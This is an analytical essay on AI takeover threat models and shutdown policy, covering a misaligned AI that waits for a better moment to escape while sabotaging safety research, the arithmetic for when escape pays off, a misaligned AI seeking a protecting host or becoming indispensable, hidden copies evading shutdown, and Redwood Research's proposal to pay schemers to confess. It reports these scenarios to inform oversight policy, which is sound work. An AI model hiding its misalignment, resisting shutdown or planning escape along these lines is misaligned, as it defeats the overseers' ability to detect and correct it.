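An AI that would lose the race today might wait until it could win, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an imaginary system that does this in March 2028. It finds several security holes in its data centre but doesn't use them, because it wouldn't gain enough to justify the risk of discovery. Meanwhile, it sabotages safety research that people find hard to check. The company never learns that the system is misaligned, and in December it deploys a stronger successor that is also misaligned and eventually takes over.

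Better shutdown arrangements would give a misaligned AI more reason to wait before acting against its overseers. The overseers might therefore see fewer warning signs as their controls improved, and could mistake this for safety.

Waiting is risky for the AI too, because its developer may replace it. It gains by waiting only if:

*chance of success later × chance of still being in use > chance of success now*

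Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of escaping for good today and would have a 3% chance in six months, but its developer has a 50% chance of replacing it by then. Waiting lowers its overall chance of escape to 1.5%, so it does better by acting now. Six months is a realistic interval, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six months after Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 three months after that.

Gruetzemacher warns that systems expecting replacement may take large risks, perhaps because they expect the next model to be better aligned. Redwood Research thinks many of them would be unwise to rely instead on their successors pursuing the same aims. Two misaligned models may have quite different aims, and a model that tried to shape its successor would have to do so secretly, whereas its own developer failed at the same task while working openly.

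An early attempt by a misaligned AI is probably better for people than a late one, because a weaker AI is more likely to fail and its failure would alert overseers to the danger. But this only holds if overseers respond by fixing the problem, and even a failed attempt could do serious damage.

### Finding a protector or becoming indispensable

An AI could also look for a host that would refuse to switch it off, such as the rogue state that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. The host would get a powerful system in return. A company could also refuse, insisting that its model was safe.

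A host that protected the AI would also control its power supply and hold its weights, so the host could retrain, copy or switch off the AI once the host had what it wanted. The AI would gain lasting safety from a host only if it could deceive the host or make itself too valuable to lose.

An AI can become valuable without misbehaving, since its value comes mostly from what developers and customers do. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: speed, concealment, redundancy, the ability to defend itself, replication, and people's dependence on it. People who depend on a system have a reason to oppose its shutdown. According to the post, early opposition will probably come as much from emotional attachment, and from what it describes as misplaced concern for the AI's welfare, as from economic dependence.

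People's dependence on an AI protects it even when overseers know every building it runs in. Anthropic objected in June that the government was recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and users regained access after 18 days. Dependence may have contributed to the quick return, but Bove also describes talks in which Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release, and notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

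### Karnofsky's argument about numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. He considers an AI that can do roughly any job a person can do remotely. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second:

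*10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years*

The hardware that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging the servers. If the AIs' hostility became obvious, people could shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they could run servers safely. They might get one by recruiting people to rent it, making a deal with a government, or falsifying records so that they could use a company's own data centre for their purposes. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs.

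Present hardware doesn't support that last step. A 10-megawatt site has room for about 700 eight-chip servers, which could hold some 11,000 long conversations at once with a model like Kimi K3. That many copies would be a formidable workforce, but Karnofsky's example has about 27,000 times as many. More efficient models would raise the number a site could run, but for now hundreds of millions of copies could run only in very large data centres, where they would be vulnerable to a shutdown.

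The argument is more convincing about the period before a shutdown. While the copies were working in known data centres, they could weaken security, win over allies and make themselves necessary. The argument also assumes that the AIs would cooperate, which is easier to believe of copies of one model than of rival companies' systems.

Karnofsky adds that keeping the number of AIs small would not be enough. If the world had few AIs but plenty of hardware for rent, an escaped AI could make many copies of itself with little competition for servers. On this view, overseers have to control the accelerators as well as the models.

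### The exercise in which unplugging failed

The response was very slow in the Washington scenario exercise in which players unplugged the world's servers and still lost. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, took part in the exercise, which was based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of rapid AI progress. The AI was easy to detect because it misbehaved conspicuously, but the shutdown took months and missed a hidden copy.

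By switching off every server, the players also switched off all the AIs that might have competed with the hidden one. At the end, most of them agreed that the hidden AI could probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand, but they didn't play this out.

AIs kept running for defence would pose the same control problem as a hunter/killer AI, and they might share the rogue system's faults. A defender could reduce the danger by running a different, weaker model on separate hardware.

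Krueger (2026) still argues, in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, that people can stop AI by targeting the chips. This is consistent with the exercise's result, since restricting chips before a dangerous system exists is much easier than hunting for one that has already escaped.

### How sure overseers need to be

Overseers will rarely be certain that a system is dangerous. One simple rule is to shut it down if:

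*probability of danger × chance that shutdown works × loss averted > cost of shutdown*

Suppose a shutdown would cost $10 billion, has a one-half chance of working, and would avert a loss of $10 trillion if it did. The probability of danger at which it becomes worthwhile is:

*$10 billion ÷ (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.2%*

Overseers should then act on a chance of one in 500. Closing 88 sites the size of Colossus 2 for a day would lose computing worth $10 billion at the rental prices used earlier.

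Delay raises the threshold because a shutdown is less likely to work once the AI has had time to copy itself. If the chance of success halves every day, it falls to an eighth of its original value after three days.

| Delay | Chance that shutdown works | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 25% | 0.4% |
| 3 days | 6% | 1.6% |
| 7 days | 0.4% | 26% |

An official who puts the danger at 1% should order the shutdown today, but the same estimate would no longer justify it by the third day.

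Waiting can still be right if it produces better evidence. Suppose an investigation would settle the question in one day. At a 1% probability of danger, the expected net benefit is $40 billion for acting at once and about $25 billion for waiting. At 0.3%, it is $5 billion for acting at once and about $7.5 billion for waiting. The two are equal at about 0.4%, so the option of a quick, reliable investigation doubles the threshold for acting at once.

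The more often monitoring gives false alarms, the less likely it is that any given alarm is real. If a real emergency begins on one day in 100,000, and monitoring catches 90% of them but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, about 0.9% of its alarms are real. That is enough to justify the $10 billion shutdown. If it gives a false alarm on one day in 100, only 0.09% are real, which is too few to justify a shutdown on the alarm alone. Overseers could still take a cheaper step, such as cutting the system's outside connections. This might cost $100 million, and if it worked as often as a shutdown, it would be worthwhile even if the probability of a real emergency were just 0.002%.

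Ordinary misbehaviour is far too common to serve as the alarm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems, according to Fortune (2026). It found 698 cases, or one in 258, in which the system acted deceptively, covertly or against the user's intentions.

Even a real order may rest on disputed evidence. In June the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws without that technique. If a government issues several such orders and turns out to be wrong, the next one will be harder to enforce.

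The rule's threshold also depends on who applies it, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, while the public could lose much more. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If a company worth that much bore the whole $10 billion cost and the disaster would ruin it, its threshold would be about 2%, ten times the public's. Even an honest company would therefore tend to wait longer than the public would want.

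These numbers are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on the size of the loss. Someone who counts human extinction as a nearly infinite loss would shut down systems on almost no evidence. A milder version of this effect appeared in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises. Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks inclined the players towards aggressive preventive action, even when that action was itself disruptive.

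### Concentrated or dispersed compute

If governments put compute in a few large sites rather than many small ones, overseers can inspect it and switch it off more easily. But an enemy can also destroy it more easily, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres showed. In the table below, compute is divided equally among the sites, and overseers have an independent 99% chance of switching off each one.

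| Sites | Chance of switching off all of them | Compute lost if an enemy destroys five sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

Supporters of concentration can also point out that it leaves fewer places from which the weights could leak, and that a short list of sites is easier for other countries to check. But an AI that gained control of one huge site would have far more compute than if it took over a small one. Shutting down a huge site would also interrupt more of other people's work.

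Dispersal protects against power cuts and accidents as well as attacks. It also lets a country close the sites under suspicion and still have some computing for hospitals, or for defence against the AI, a reserve that the players in Washington did not have.

The conflict is less severe if every dispersed site is listed and has a reliable off switch. If the chance of switching off each site rose from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of switching off all 100 would rise from 37% to 90%. Regular tests, staff on site and separate power controls could help achieve that reliability. Dispersal becomes much more dangerous when the sites are also secret, because a government that hides them from enemies may hide them from its own regulators too.

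Linking all the sites to one central switch would make a shutdown faster but, like a chip-licensing service, would give attackers a new target. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) exaggerates this danger, but local switches that need a person in the building would be slower and safer from attack.

Rivalry is likely to push governments to disperse their compute, because they have long experience of foreign attacks and none of a rogue superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and so may underestimate the risk of a rogue AI. The paper adds that this complacency could also make preventive war less likely, since a government would be very unlikely to attack a nuclear power over an activity it thought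 harmless.

Diplomacy can reduce the part of this problem that comes from fear of attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convincingly promise not to use powerful AI to crush its adversaries. It concludes that a rival already sure of the opposite would be hard to convince, but that the promise could reassure an uncertain rival enough to keep it from starting a war. If both sides were less afraid of attack, they would also have less reason to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make the centres easier for their own overseers to switch off.

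### Preparation as a deterrent to an AI

Governments try to deter one another from racing to superintelligence. Gruetzemacher suggests that preparation could also deter an AI considering a takeover, because it would have to plan around more obstacles and would be less sure of success. He recommends measures that rely on physical limits, which software cannot override. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received permission from equipment under human control, and power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no hacker could bypass. If an AI tampered with an automatic circuit breaker, the breaker should disconnect the system by default.

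The AI would also have to believe that people would use their most drastic measures. It might reasonably doubt that a government would cut the power to a whole country if millions could die as a result. The stocks of food and medicine that Gruetzemacher recommends would therefore make the threat more believable. Measures that cause little disruption are easier to believe, because a developer that routinely pauses suspicious agents has already shown that it is willing to do so.

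Deterrence would not prevent accidents, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, or deter a system that ignored the consequences of its actions. It might also lead a patient AI to hide for longer. It would be weakest against a system that expected its developer to replace it soon, because that system would have little to lose.

Redwood Research's proposal would give such a system something to lose. The developer would offer to pay it for revealing its misalignment, reporting security holes and ending any sabotage. A foundation would spend the money on the AI's behalf, within limits that prevented harm. Most of it would stay in trust until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. Redwood Research thinks this could work best with systems that have less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting power, since they have few better alternatives. Effective shutdown measures would make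 those alternatives even worse, so the developer could offer less.

Trust is the main obstacle. An AI can't sue a company that breaks a promise, and the AI would normally forget the negotiation while the company kept a record of everything it had admitted. Redwood Research suggests developers could build a reputation for keeping promises by making small payments promptly when a model shows an improvement they can verify. They would also have to avoid rewarding models that only pretended to be misaligned. If the proposal worked, overseers could learn about a hidden danger while the system was still in a building they controlled.
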